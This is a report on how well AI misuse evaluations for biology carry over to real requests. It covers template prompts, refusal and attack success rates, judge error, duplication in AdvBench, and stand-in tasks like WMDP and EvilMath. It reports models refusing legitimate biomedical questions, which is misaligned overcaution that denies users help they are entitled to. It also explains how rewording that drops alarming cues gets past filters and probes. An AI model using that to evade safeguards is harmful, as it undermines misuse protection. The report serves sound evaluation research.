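# External validity of AI misuse evaluations: from template prompts to realistic biology requests

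## What does a misuse evaluation measure, and when does its result transfer?

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system will help someone do harm. In biology, the worry is that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help a person make a weapon out of a pathogen or a toxin. Developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from helping with misuse, and then check whether they work. The simplest check is to send the system a list of harmful requests and count how many it declines.

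The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, classifies this kind of refusal test as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that is easy to rerun and allows comparison between models. It distinguishes benchmarks from red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system and adapt to its answers, and from controlled studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only a search engine. A quick way to write benchmark questions is to fill the slots in a single sentence pattern with different terms, or to use a generator that keeps producing the same few patterns. This report calls the results template prompts. Few people type like that, so a good score on template prompts doesn't show how the safeguards handle realistically worded requests. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for cases beyond those tested.

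### The path of one prompt

In a deployed system, a placeholder prompt such as "Explain how to carry out step A with agent B", where A and B stand for something dangerous, may go through a provider filter before it reaches the model. A provider filter is a separate system, run by the model's provider, that blocks a request or an answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had one. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened each prompt for several sensitive subjects, including biology and chemistry, and flagged prompts never reached the model.

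If the prompt gets through, the model may still decline it. This is called a model refusal, and it comes from training on examples and feedback that favour declining such requests. If the model starts to answer, another filter can still block the response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, describes a fast classifier that checks for biological and other sensitive content and passes anything it flags to a slower "safety reasoner", a second model that sorts responses by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones.

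A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether the final output counts as harmful compliance. The judge is part of the evaluation, not the product.

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful prompts. The input filter blocks 90, the model refuses 70 of the remaining 110, and the output filter stops another 10. The judge finds harmful content in 12 of the 30 answers that come back. The refusal rate, the share of requests that the model or a provider filter declines, is 170 out of 200, or 85%. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests judged to have received the harmful content asked for, is 12 out of 200, or 6%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because the other 18 answers were neither refusals nor judged harmful. Neither rate describes the model alone. The model refused 64% of the prompts that reached it, but the input filter had already removed 90 that were probably easier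 to recognise.

Evaluators have to choose what counts as a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts any explicit block by the provider and any successful call that returns nothing, and three judge models classify the remaining responses by strict majority vote. This rule is sensible for measuring what a user would get, but it combines the effects of the provider's filter and the model in one number, and it would count an empty reply with an unrelated technical cause as a refusal. With Claude Fable 5, the result also depended on how the prompt was sent. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, while in Anthropic's own apps the same prompt went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. An evaluator who did not search the logs could attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5.

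A refusal rate describes a particular configuration of a model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested alone on OpenAI's own biology prompts, scored 0.998 for safe responses in the most severe category. When the nonprofit SecureBio used its own benchmark to test a configuration with safeguards switched on, the system declined 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to decline. The second score is lower despite the added safeguards, but the results don't contradict each other, because the prompts and the policies behind them differed and a response can be safe without being a refusal. Comparing the two figures would require a way to say what each one estimates.

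### What the number is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack success rates to survival rates in clinical trials. A trial measures survival among its own patients to estimate survival among patients in general. An attack success rate is also an estimate, but they argue that evaluators seldom specify what it is meant to estimate.

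Their remedy is to write down what they call a probabilistic threat model before any testing. It has three components. One is a distribution over harmful requests, the target distribution, meaning the population of requests about which the evaluation is meant to support a conclusion. Another is the true success criterion, written s, which returns 1 if a response really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it is not; for a company policy, one can think of s as an expert ruling on whether the response broke the policy. The last is the set of conditions, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and what information the attacker has. For a system L and a single attempt per request, the quantity of interest is then

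α = Pr( s(L(P), P) = 1 ), with the request P drawn from the target distribution.

What the evaluator computes is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ), Pᵢ), summed over the n prompts actually used,

where J is the judge. Two substitutions separate the lines: a finite set of prompts replaces the target distribution, and the judge replaces the true criterion. Writing more prompts does not repair either of them. A thousand fillings of one template will give a narrow confidence interval around the refusal rate for that template, which may be the wrong quantity.

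Test conditions can distort a result as much as the prompts can. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 against the same model. The higher score counted a request as a success if, roughly, any of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the lower one allowed a single response. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a request with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds about 98% of the time over 392 attempts. The scores therefore don't show whether the two methods differ in strength.

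The same researchers also examined a set of prompts written to break providers' usage policies. Of the ten filed under political activities, they judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Answering such prompts therefore doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five harm benchmarks into prompt sets and scoring methods, then ran every prompt set under every scoring method on 13 open models. A model's unsafe rate varied by a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scoring method changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. They call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. All five prompt sets also grew out of similar provider policies, so the 0.099 figure doesn't show how much results would change between template prompts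 and realistic requests. Still, a test of how wording affects results has to keep the scoring method fixed, because otherwise the effects of wording and scoring can't be separated.

Probably nobody outside a few companies and agencies has even a small sample of requests from people planning a biological attack, and such people would not identify themselves. Developers can see their own traffic, but when OpenAI builds safety tests from production conversations, it deliberately picks cases that existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The designers of a biology evaluation therefore stipulate its target distribution, for instance requests from a novice with bad intentions or from a trained microbiologist. Each choice gives a different true refusal rate for the same system.

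### Content, construct and external validity

Psychologists and education researchers have long had names for the ways a test can miss its target, and AI evaluators have borrowed them.

Content validity is whether the items cover the relevant domain (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). A cell-biology exam with fifty questions on mitochondria and none on membranes lacks it, however well each question is written. Construct validity is whether the test measures the attribute it is meant to measure. A test of whether software can recognise poisonous plants lacks it if every poisonous specimen lies on a white background, because the software could score perfectly by detecting the background. External validity is how far findings generalise across contexts or settings, a definition that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes from earlier work. A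 bird-recognition test that uses museum photographs lacks it if a program that passes the test fails on hikers' phone pictures, even if the test is otherwise flawless.

The plant example is closest to the worry about templates. If every harmful prompt in a set contains an openly alarming word, called a triggering cue, a high refusal rate might mean that the model recognizes danger or only that it recognizes the word. The only way to tell is to make the same requests without the word.

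Some evidence suggests that refusing harmful requests is not a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench's 400 prompts and found that a single underlying tendency to refuse could not account for which models passed which items. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario and copyright requests predicted held-out results better than the best single-factor model (a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322, where lower is better). The factors for direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.785, so a model that does well on one kind usually does well on the other, though not always. Without the copyright requests, two factors still predicted results better than one, but by a smaller margin, and Stewart and colleagues do not claim that these are two distinct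 traits.

HarmBench's direct items and scenario items differ in both content and phrasing, so the correlation cannot separate the effects of the two. An evaluator would need to separate them to explain why a result fails to transfer.

### The transfer gap and its two parts

The transfer gap here is the refusal rate on template prompts minus the refusal rate on realistic requests from the target distribution. A positive gap means that the template score overstates how well the safeguards work on realistic requests, and a negative gap means that it understates this.

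A template prompt can differ from a realistic request in its surface form, which covers wording, length, tone and framing. It can also differ in content, because evaluators often use a surrogate harmful task, a safer or easier-to-grade task in place of a truly dangerous one. The wording gap is the change in refusal rate when the content stays the same and the surface form is new. The content gap is the change when the surface form stays the same and the content is new. To see both, an evaluator needs four sets of prompts. Here are invented refusal rates for an imaginary system:

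| | Template wording | Realistic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate content | 95% | 80% |
| Content of real concern | 90% | 60% |

The published score would be the 95% at top left, but the score that matters is the 60% at bottom right, so the transfer gap is 35 percentage points. If the wording changes first (along the top row, then down), rewording lowers the score by 15 points and the change of content lowers it by 20. If the content changes first (down, then across), the content lowers the score by 5 points and the wording by 30. Both routes add up to 35, and neither is the correct way to divide the gap. The splits differ because, in this made-up system, rewording lowers the score more when the content is of real concern. An evaluator who can work only with surrogate tasks sees only the top row, and would report a wording gap of 15 points, half the 30-point gap for content of real concern.

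The split is also valid only if rewording a request doesn't change what is being requested. If the rewriter softens the request into a question a student might fairly ask, refusing less often is correct behavior.

A transfer gap of zero is not a good result by itself, because a system that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing both have a gap of zero. Evaluators therefore also need harmless requests to measure over-refusal, the declining of legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which put biological research prompts to 19 models, uses Youden's index for this purpose. In its basic form, the index is the refusal rate on hazardous requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so both of those systems score zero. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of hazardous requests and 4.7% of harmless ones, which gives an index of about 78 points. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,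 refused a smaller share of both and scores about 65.

### Why biology is a hard case

Dangerous and ordinary work in biology share most of their vocabulary. Vaccine researchers, hospital laboratories and people with bad intentions all have reason to ask about pathogens, growth conditions and doses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filters may block legitimate scientific queries at a high rate. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), for example, the model refused medical board-exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and physiology, as well as textbook presentations of inherited metabolic disease. The testers could not tell from outside which safeguard was responsible. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) attributes refusals more generally to the surface language of a request rather than the underlying biology. If that holds widely, refusal rates in biology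 should differ greatly between template prompts and realistic requests. Realistic phrasing could raise or lower the rate, depending on whether it adds or removes an alarming word.

Overlap in vocabulary also makes the true success criterion hard to define. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* concludes that no benchmark can define a single correct pattern of refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced SecureBio's benchmark, which addresses this by dividing its 542 expert-curated prompts into three sets: catastrophic risks, biomedical research that others could exploit, and related ordinary biology. That helps, but the right answer can still depend on who is asking, which a bare list of prompts doesn't specify. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both run programmes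 that relax some safeguards for vetted life scientists.

The more faithfully a test item reproduces a dangerous request, the riskier it is to publish. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) keeps its most hazardous tier of items behind a signed attestation, and OpenAI, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, says that it withholds details that could help bad actors get around its safeguards. These are good reasons for secrecy, but readers who cannot see the prompts cannot check their content validity. Publishing even milder items is risky because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a benchmark that ends up in a model's training data stops being a valid instrument for that model. Outside researchers are left working mostly with surrogate content, the top row of the table, while the developers and the few testers they admit can fill in the bottom row.

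## Why can prompts built from templates make a safeguard look stronger than it is?

To make a set of template prompts, designers list categories of harm, write sentence patterns with empty slots, fill the slots and filter the results. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, documented each step in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). One of its seven harm categories combined biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons with high-yield explosives. AI safety experts wrote 725 sentence fragments describing harmful activities or viewpoints, and two other experts checked each fragment. The team then put the fragments into 32 templates, such as "How do I do X?", "Should I do X?" and "I am going to do X. What do you think?", where X is the activity.

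The templates produced 43,090 prompts. The weapons category grew from 110 fragments to 2,290 prompts, about 21 per fragment. The hate category had another slot for the name of a group, so the 65 fragments written for malicious users became 26,530 prompts, over 60% of the benchmark. The size of a template set therefore depends more on its slots than on the variety of its requests. MLCommons acknowledged that the method scales well but lacks diversity, and that the prompts might not closely resemble real use.

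Other teams fill the slots from databases or regulations. RefusalBench inserts protein and organism names from public databases into fixed descriptions of protein-design tasks. *SoSBench* (2025) builds 3,000 science prompts around terms that US regulations class as hazardous, then swaps in specialist synonyms. Templates are common, but many datasets don't use them. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 26 expanded templates written by people, while 70 were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them.

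Prompts written by a language model can also be repetitive without a template. The review found that 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 were written entirely by language models. An older example is AdvBench, a public set that many safety papers use. A single open model generated its 520 prompts, according to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026). *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses deliberately uniform prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, all 12 to 14 words long and phrased as direct commands.

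Filtering usually removes near-copies and prompts outside the intended scope. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* combined AdvBench, two other public sets and 30 handwritten prompts into a pool of 1,063, then filtered it to 875. Filtering reduces repetition, but it can't add wordings that the generator never produced.

### How template-like is ClearHarm?

*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose categories of requests that a model should refuse, and chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. In the same conversation, they asked for examples of each, which gave them 179 prompts.

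One model wrote all of ClearHarm's prompts in one conversation, under an instruction to use the same mix of grammatical structures in every category. ClearHarm is not a template set in the strict sense, because it has no fixed sentence with slots, but its biology prompts have the same mix of structures as its nuclear ones. If a system refuses fewer biological prompts than nuclear ones, the evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that grammar is not the reason. However, a microbiologist with a question about a culture probably doesn't phrase it the way an engineer asks about a reactor. The announcement doesn't give the number of structures or measure how similar the prompts are, but the prompts are public, so anyone could check.

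ClearHarm also restricts the content of its prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted "single-use" requests, which are useful only for offence and should be refused in any framing or context. A short request can meet that standard only if the harm is plain from the request itself, and the simplest way to make it plain is to name the weapon or the intention. This makes ClearHarm easy to score and probably makes its prompts easier to recognise than requests from a person who gives no reason for asking.

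FAR.AI reports that many attacks which seemed effective on older prompt sets extracted much less from models on ClearHarm. Models may be better at protecting the most dangerous information, or ClearHarm's prompts may make the danger unusually obvious. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because ClearHarm differs from the older sets in both content and wording. FAR.AI presents ClearHarm as a starting point for testing attacks, which rewrite the prompts, and not as a sample of what people ask.

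### What a fixed pattern is good for

The main advantage of templates is that they control what differs between prompts. RefusalBench arranges its 141 prompts in 47 groups of three, keeps the task the same within each group and changes only the target protein and its risk class. It also checks that prompts at different risk levels don't differ in length or technical vocabulary. If refusals rise with risk, the wording of the task can't explain the increase. Natural requests would not allow this comparison, because people who ask about different things also word their requests differently.

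Fixed patterns also let an evaluator run the same test on every model and category, and a script can fill the slots with almost no effort. The responses are easier to judge too. Three annotators who labelled 1,320 responses for MLCommons agreed unanimously on 85.4% of them and found the work relatively straightforward because the prompts were so clear-cut.

Safety is another reason benchmarks use generic templates. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* left out hazard-specific terms so that the consortium could share the prompts openly. In RefusalBench's most harmful module, the template text is generic and the hazard comes entirely from the names inserted into it. The benchmark's criteria and results are published, but the finished prompts are withheld.

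Blunt prompts are also good at exposing weak safeguards. That module has 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and the testers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. Three models refused only 1 of the 75 attempts, which is enough to conclude, without testing more realistic wording, that they have very little protection against such requests. Seven models refused all 75, which is harder to interpret.

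### How much of AdvBench repeats itself?

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in AdvBench and in the 200 standard prompts of HarmBench. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A prompt counted as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

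At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, but this was still over four times the 3.5% in its mathematics sample.

The 11% figure counts only prompts with no near-copy in the set, so AdvBench contains more than 57 different requests. A set made of 50 pairs of near-copies, for example, would have no unique prompts by this definition but would contain 50 different requests. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of the 520 prompts, or about 40%.

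The figures also depend on the method. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* also removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.85, and it kept 360 AdvBench prompts and all 200 from HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter kept far fewer at a more permissive threshold, so the two procedures measure different things, and a threshold of 0.85 in one is not equivalent to 0.85 in the other. The choice of mathematics problems probably widens the contrast too, since each problem describes a different situation in several sentences, while AdvBench consists of short commands. Still, both methods found heavy repetition in AdvBench and less in HarmBench.

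Repeated prompts change a safeguard's score by giving some requests more weight than others. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts are near-copies of one request that the safeguard refuses, and the other 70 are distinct. If the safeguard also refuses 49 of those 70, it scores 79%. Counting each distinct request once gives 50 out of 71, or 70%. Near-copies could just as easily inflate the failures, but a generator that often repeats the most familiar examples of harm will tend to copy the requests that safeguards handle best.

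### Why familiar prompts are easier to refuse

Triggering cues are the most direct cause of scores that are too high. Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, after removing instructions such as "write" and "create". Most of the entries had openly criminal or sensitive meanings. Some phrases contained only ordinary words that together signal a wish to avoid detection. Golchin and Wetter's rewording experiment suggests that such cues account for many of the refusals.

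They also argue that even minimally capable bad actors rarely speak so openly. This is plausible for someone who expects a filter, but they base it on the security literature and general reasoning about attackers, not on a sample of malicious requests. The strength of the argument also depends on which users the prompts are meant to represent. Half the prompts in *AILuminate* (2025), the successor to MLCommons's first benchmark, represent a "naive" user who asks for harmful material outright, and blunt language is realistic for that user. Cues are a bigger problem for claims about cautious users, who are presumably a larger worry in biology.

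Developers may also have trained a safeguard on the prompts used to test it. AdvBench is public, so a developer can train a model or filter on its prompts or on new examples with the same patterns. In StrongREJECT, another public set, 25 of the 313 prompts come directly from AdvBench, so a safeguard trained on AdvBench would also have been trained on 8% of StrongREJECT.

Two studies of filters suggest how much this can matter. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that an existing attack detector had a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts from a set published after the detector's release, it scored zero, meaning it flagged none of the harmful ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filter models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance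 on novel prompts, which it takes as a sign of contaminated training data. Neither result isolates the effect of memorisation, because the new prompts may simply be harder, and the detector in *GuardNet* may have faced a kind of request it wasn't built to catch.

The evidence about the companies' own tests is weaker. Golchin and Wetter infer that internal evaluations and safety training probably rely on the same cues, because developers also concluded that their models were reasonably safe, but the models then failed on reworded prompts. However, developers could have reached that conclusion using quite different prompts that happened to miss the same weakness. Checking the inference would require access to the internal prompts, which are mostly secret.

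MLCommons tried to address the problem in *AILuminate*. Three suppliers wrote novel prompts, and fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. The consortium keeps the official set of 12,000 confidential. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate in, because a system that does well on the old prompts and worse on the new ones has probably been fitted to the old ones. Secrecy deals with memorisation of particular prompts but does less about shared patterns, since a developer who knows the categories and sees the public sample can train on similar sentences. The suppliers could also write variants of their own seed prompts, as long as the variants were not essentially the same.

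### Filters tuned on the same patterns

Many filters give each prompt a score and block it above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold by looking at examples, trying to catch harmful prompts without blocking too many harmless ones. A hypothetical filter might give template prompts scores above 0.9 and ordinary harmless questions scores below 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 would classify all of these prompts correctly. But if realistic harmful requests score around 0.5, the filter would miss nearly all of them, and testing it on more template prompts would not reveal the problem.

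Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed how a detector can look stronger than it is. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets. When probes trained on two harmful sets were tested on two others, HarmBench and AdvBench, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points.

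To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A probe that recognised harm should have let these sentences through. On the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts, the probes got only 21% to 29% right and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless sentences to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the probes had been reacting largely to the form of the sentence. They also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

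These were research probes, and a commercial filter is trained on much more varied data. A similar experiment on a deployed biology filter would be more useful and would need only harmless sentences. The results still show that a probe can score almost perfectly on familiar patterns while barely being able to recognise harm.

### Narrow coverage

A list of categories can leave out the requests that matter most. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* excludes requests that are dangerous only in context, because the consortium wanted prompts with one clear answer. It also excludes requests for knowledge that would help an attacker but is harmless in itself. In biology, these exclusions cover much of what a capable person would plausibly ask through a series of ordinary-looking questions.

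Science benchmarks can be narrow in other ways. In *Forbidden Science* (2025), which tests refusals in biology, chemistry and computer security, controlled substances make up 86% of the biochemistry topics. It creates variants by substituting verbs in a single question, which adds prompts without adding topics. *SciHazard* (2026) criticizes earlier science sets for mostly testing simple facts about a substance. Its generator looks for three technical obstacles to misusing each regulated substance and writes questions about them. This should produce deeper questions, but applying the same routine to every substance may well give the questions a pattern of their own.

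A broad average hides gaps of this sort. *AILuminate* has 1,000 official prompts in each of 12 categories, and biological weapons share a category with four other kinds of weapon. If a fifth of that category's prompts concerned biology, a safeguard could fail all 200 of them and still handle 98.3% of the benchmark correctly. MLCommons publishes a grade for each category, which helps, but the same failure would still leave a score of 80% in that category.

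### How many prompts are 160 prompts?

Suppose an evaluator makes 160 prompts from eight templates, 20 from each, and the safeguard refuses them all. If the prompts were independent, a safeguard with failure rate p would refuse all 160 with probability (1 − p)^160. That probability is 0.05 when p = 1.9%, so the evaluator would report with 95% confidence that the safeguard fails on fewer than about 2% of such requests.

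Prompts from one template are not independent. If a system refuses one filling, it will probably refuse the next, because most of the sentence is the same. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. At r = 0, one outcome gives no information about the other, and at r = 1 all prompts from a template succeed or fail together. With m prompts per template, the variance of a template's average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the prompts were independent. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information:

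effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With n = 160, m = 20 and r = 0.5, the factor is 10.5 and the effective sample size is about 15. With zero failures in 15 independent prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 18%.

| Correlation r within a template | Effective number of prompts | Upper 95% bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1.9% |
| 0.022 | 113 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5.3% |
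| 0.5 | 15 | 18% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the bound depends heavily on it. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because the outcomes don't vary. The evaluator would have to use an estimate from another system or a harder test.

One possible estimate comes from RefusalBench, which measured a correlation of only about 0.022 among results for the same prompt. If results within a template were correlated that weakly, the problem would nearly disappear. But the measurement pools 18 models that behave very differently, and their disagreements hide how consistent each model is on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, successive versions of a single model, both refused 75% of the attempts on the main benchmark and disagreed on just 6 of 703 matched attempts. If each attempt were an independent draw with a 75% chance of refusal, they would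 have disagreed on about 264. For these models, then, the prompt almost completely determines the outcome. Two fillings of one template will be less alike than two repeats of the same prompt, so the right value for templates is probably well above 0.022 but below 1.

*RefusalBench* gives each of the seven models that refused all 75 attempts a 95% interval from 95.1% to 100%. This treats five repeats of 15 prompts as 75 independent results. If the repeats add almost no information, the effective sample size is 15, and the same formula puts the lower end at about 80%. The 15 prompts also come from only eight templates, which would lower it further. The choice of what to count as independent also affects the paper's estimate that the odds of refusal are 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest. The interval runs from 14.6 to 30.3 if results are grouped by prompt and from 5.7 to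 77.6 if they are grouped by model. *RefusalBench* calls the wider interval the honest answer.

Adding more fillings to the same templates barely helps. With eight templates and a within-template correlation of r = 0.5, the effective sample size can never exceed 16, even with a million prompts. Adding eight new templates with one prompt each would increase it more than any number of extra fillings.

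### When the score is too low

Template sets and other quickly written sets can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is, because some of their "harmful" prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the political items in one such set, the usage-policy prompts, were mostly borderline. The full set has 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories. Sent without any attack, they had success rates from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was between 0.8 and 0.94.

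These results don't necessarily mean that the models had almost no safeguards. One of the adult-content prompts asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and answering it doesn't violate any reasonable reading of the policies. A model that refused to answer would have scored better but been less helpful to its users.

The judge can add errors of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a judge correctly flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, a system with a true attack success rate of α will on average receive a score of

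TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

For a strong safeguard, the second term can easily dominate. If α is 1%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, the expected score is 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate.

Judges also err in the other direction, by passing unsafe responses. The automatic judge in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* flagged 4.8% of 560,170 responses as unsafe. People checked 660 flagged responses and 660 unflagged ones, and found that 302 of the flagged responses were not unsafe, while 88 of the unflagged ones were unsafe. Because there were far more unflagged responses, about 15% of all responses would be unsafe if those rates held throughout, three times the judge's figure. This is only a rough estimate, since the samples were chosen to cover every model and category, not to represent the whole. It does suggest that the judge's errors made the systems look safer on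 balance.

In biology, dual-use requests are the most likely source of safeguard scores that are too low. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that in some existing prompts, a single word makes an otherwise acceptable request harmful. An attack that removes the word and gets an answer will count as a success, though any developer would allow the remaining request. RefusalBench has a similar ambiguity because its index counts refusing dual-use prompts as correct, even though these prompts, which concern dangerous organisms or toxins, have a legitimate research framing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of these prompts and 96% of the attempts in the module without the research framing. Its safeguards look poor by the first figure and strong by the second, and which is closer to the truth depends on whether a model should help with the research.

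## How are stand-in harmful tasks built, and what do they stand in for?

Most outside evaluators test safeguards on stand-in harmful tasks, so their conclusions depend on how closely those tasks resemble the dangerous ones, even when the prompts are worded naturally.

The most obvious reason to use stand-in tasks is that real ones are dangerous. A collection of real requests with correct answers would be a manual for an attacker, and even a list of steps can reveal too much. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) restrict their ordered list of 117 attack-related tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

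The law also limits what evaluators can test. Developing a biological weapon is a crime in most countries, and many governments control who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, so evaluators can't check a harmful answer by following it. Experts have to grade the written answer instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes such a test, in which people used a model to write a laboratory plan, and warns that the scores don't show whether the plans would work.

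Even written answers are hard to grade. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues point out that judging an answer to a weapons question takes expertise that both human and model judges may lack. The grader also needs to know how well the same model would have answered without its safeguards, and outsiders rarely have access to that version. Evaluation by human experts is also often slow and expensive, according to RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*.

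A stand-in task can resemble a dangerous one by requiring the same knowledge or by triggering the same refusal. Many stand-ins do only one of these, including the most widely used biology set.

### Questions that test knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity (1,273 questions), cybersecurity and chemical security in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The questions test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, and the team removed sensitive information before releasing them. The inference is that a model that can answer these questions probably knows much of the dangerous material too.

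Researchers also use WMDP to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, a method does well if the model's accuracy falls on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions but not on a general exam. This relies on the reverse inference, that a model that has lost the neighbouring knowledge has probably lost the dangerous knowledge too.

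Both inferences are shaky. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that in earlier studies GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP questions correctly, yet a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. Those models were much weaker than today's, but the results show that a good score doesn't necessarily mean practical help. An attacker's problem is open-ended and doesn't come with four answers to choose from, as WMDP questions do.

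High scores have also become common. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer give useful information, although a harder set still separates newer models from older ones. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks nearly always miss many complications of real work, so it is hard to tell what near-perfect scores imply about risk.

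WMDP is even less suitable as a test of refusal. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. Answering was reasonable, since Li and colleagues had filtered the questions for safety, but it means that a system with strong safeguards would get nearly the same refusal rate as one with none. To test safeguards with harmless or nearly harmless content, an evaluator has to make the model refuse it.

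### Harmless tasks that a model is made to refuse

Nikolić and colleagues wanted to measure how good a model's answers are once someone has got around its safeguards. They chose questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They mainly used 1,000 biosecurity questions from WMDP and 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

They induced refusals in three ways. The simplest was a system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation) telling the model not to answer questions on the topic. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further) on thousands of questions paired with refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's existing safety training and rewrote the mathematics problems to sound criminal.

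Refusal rates varied by model. Given the instruction, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 69.5% of the mathematics problems, the middle version 99.6% and the largest 78.3%. After fine-tuning, the two smaller versions refused about 95%. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems, which Nikolić and colleagues call EvilMath.

To make EvilMath, GPT-4o rewrote each math problem with a sinister context but kept the numbers and the logic. A sum about apples might become a sum about weapons. If Haiku answered the new version, GPT-4o tried another sensitive topic, up to five times.

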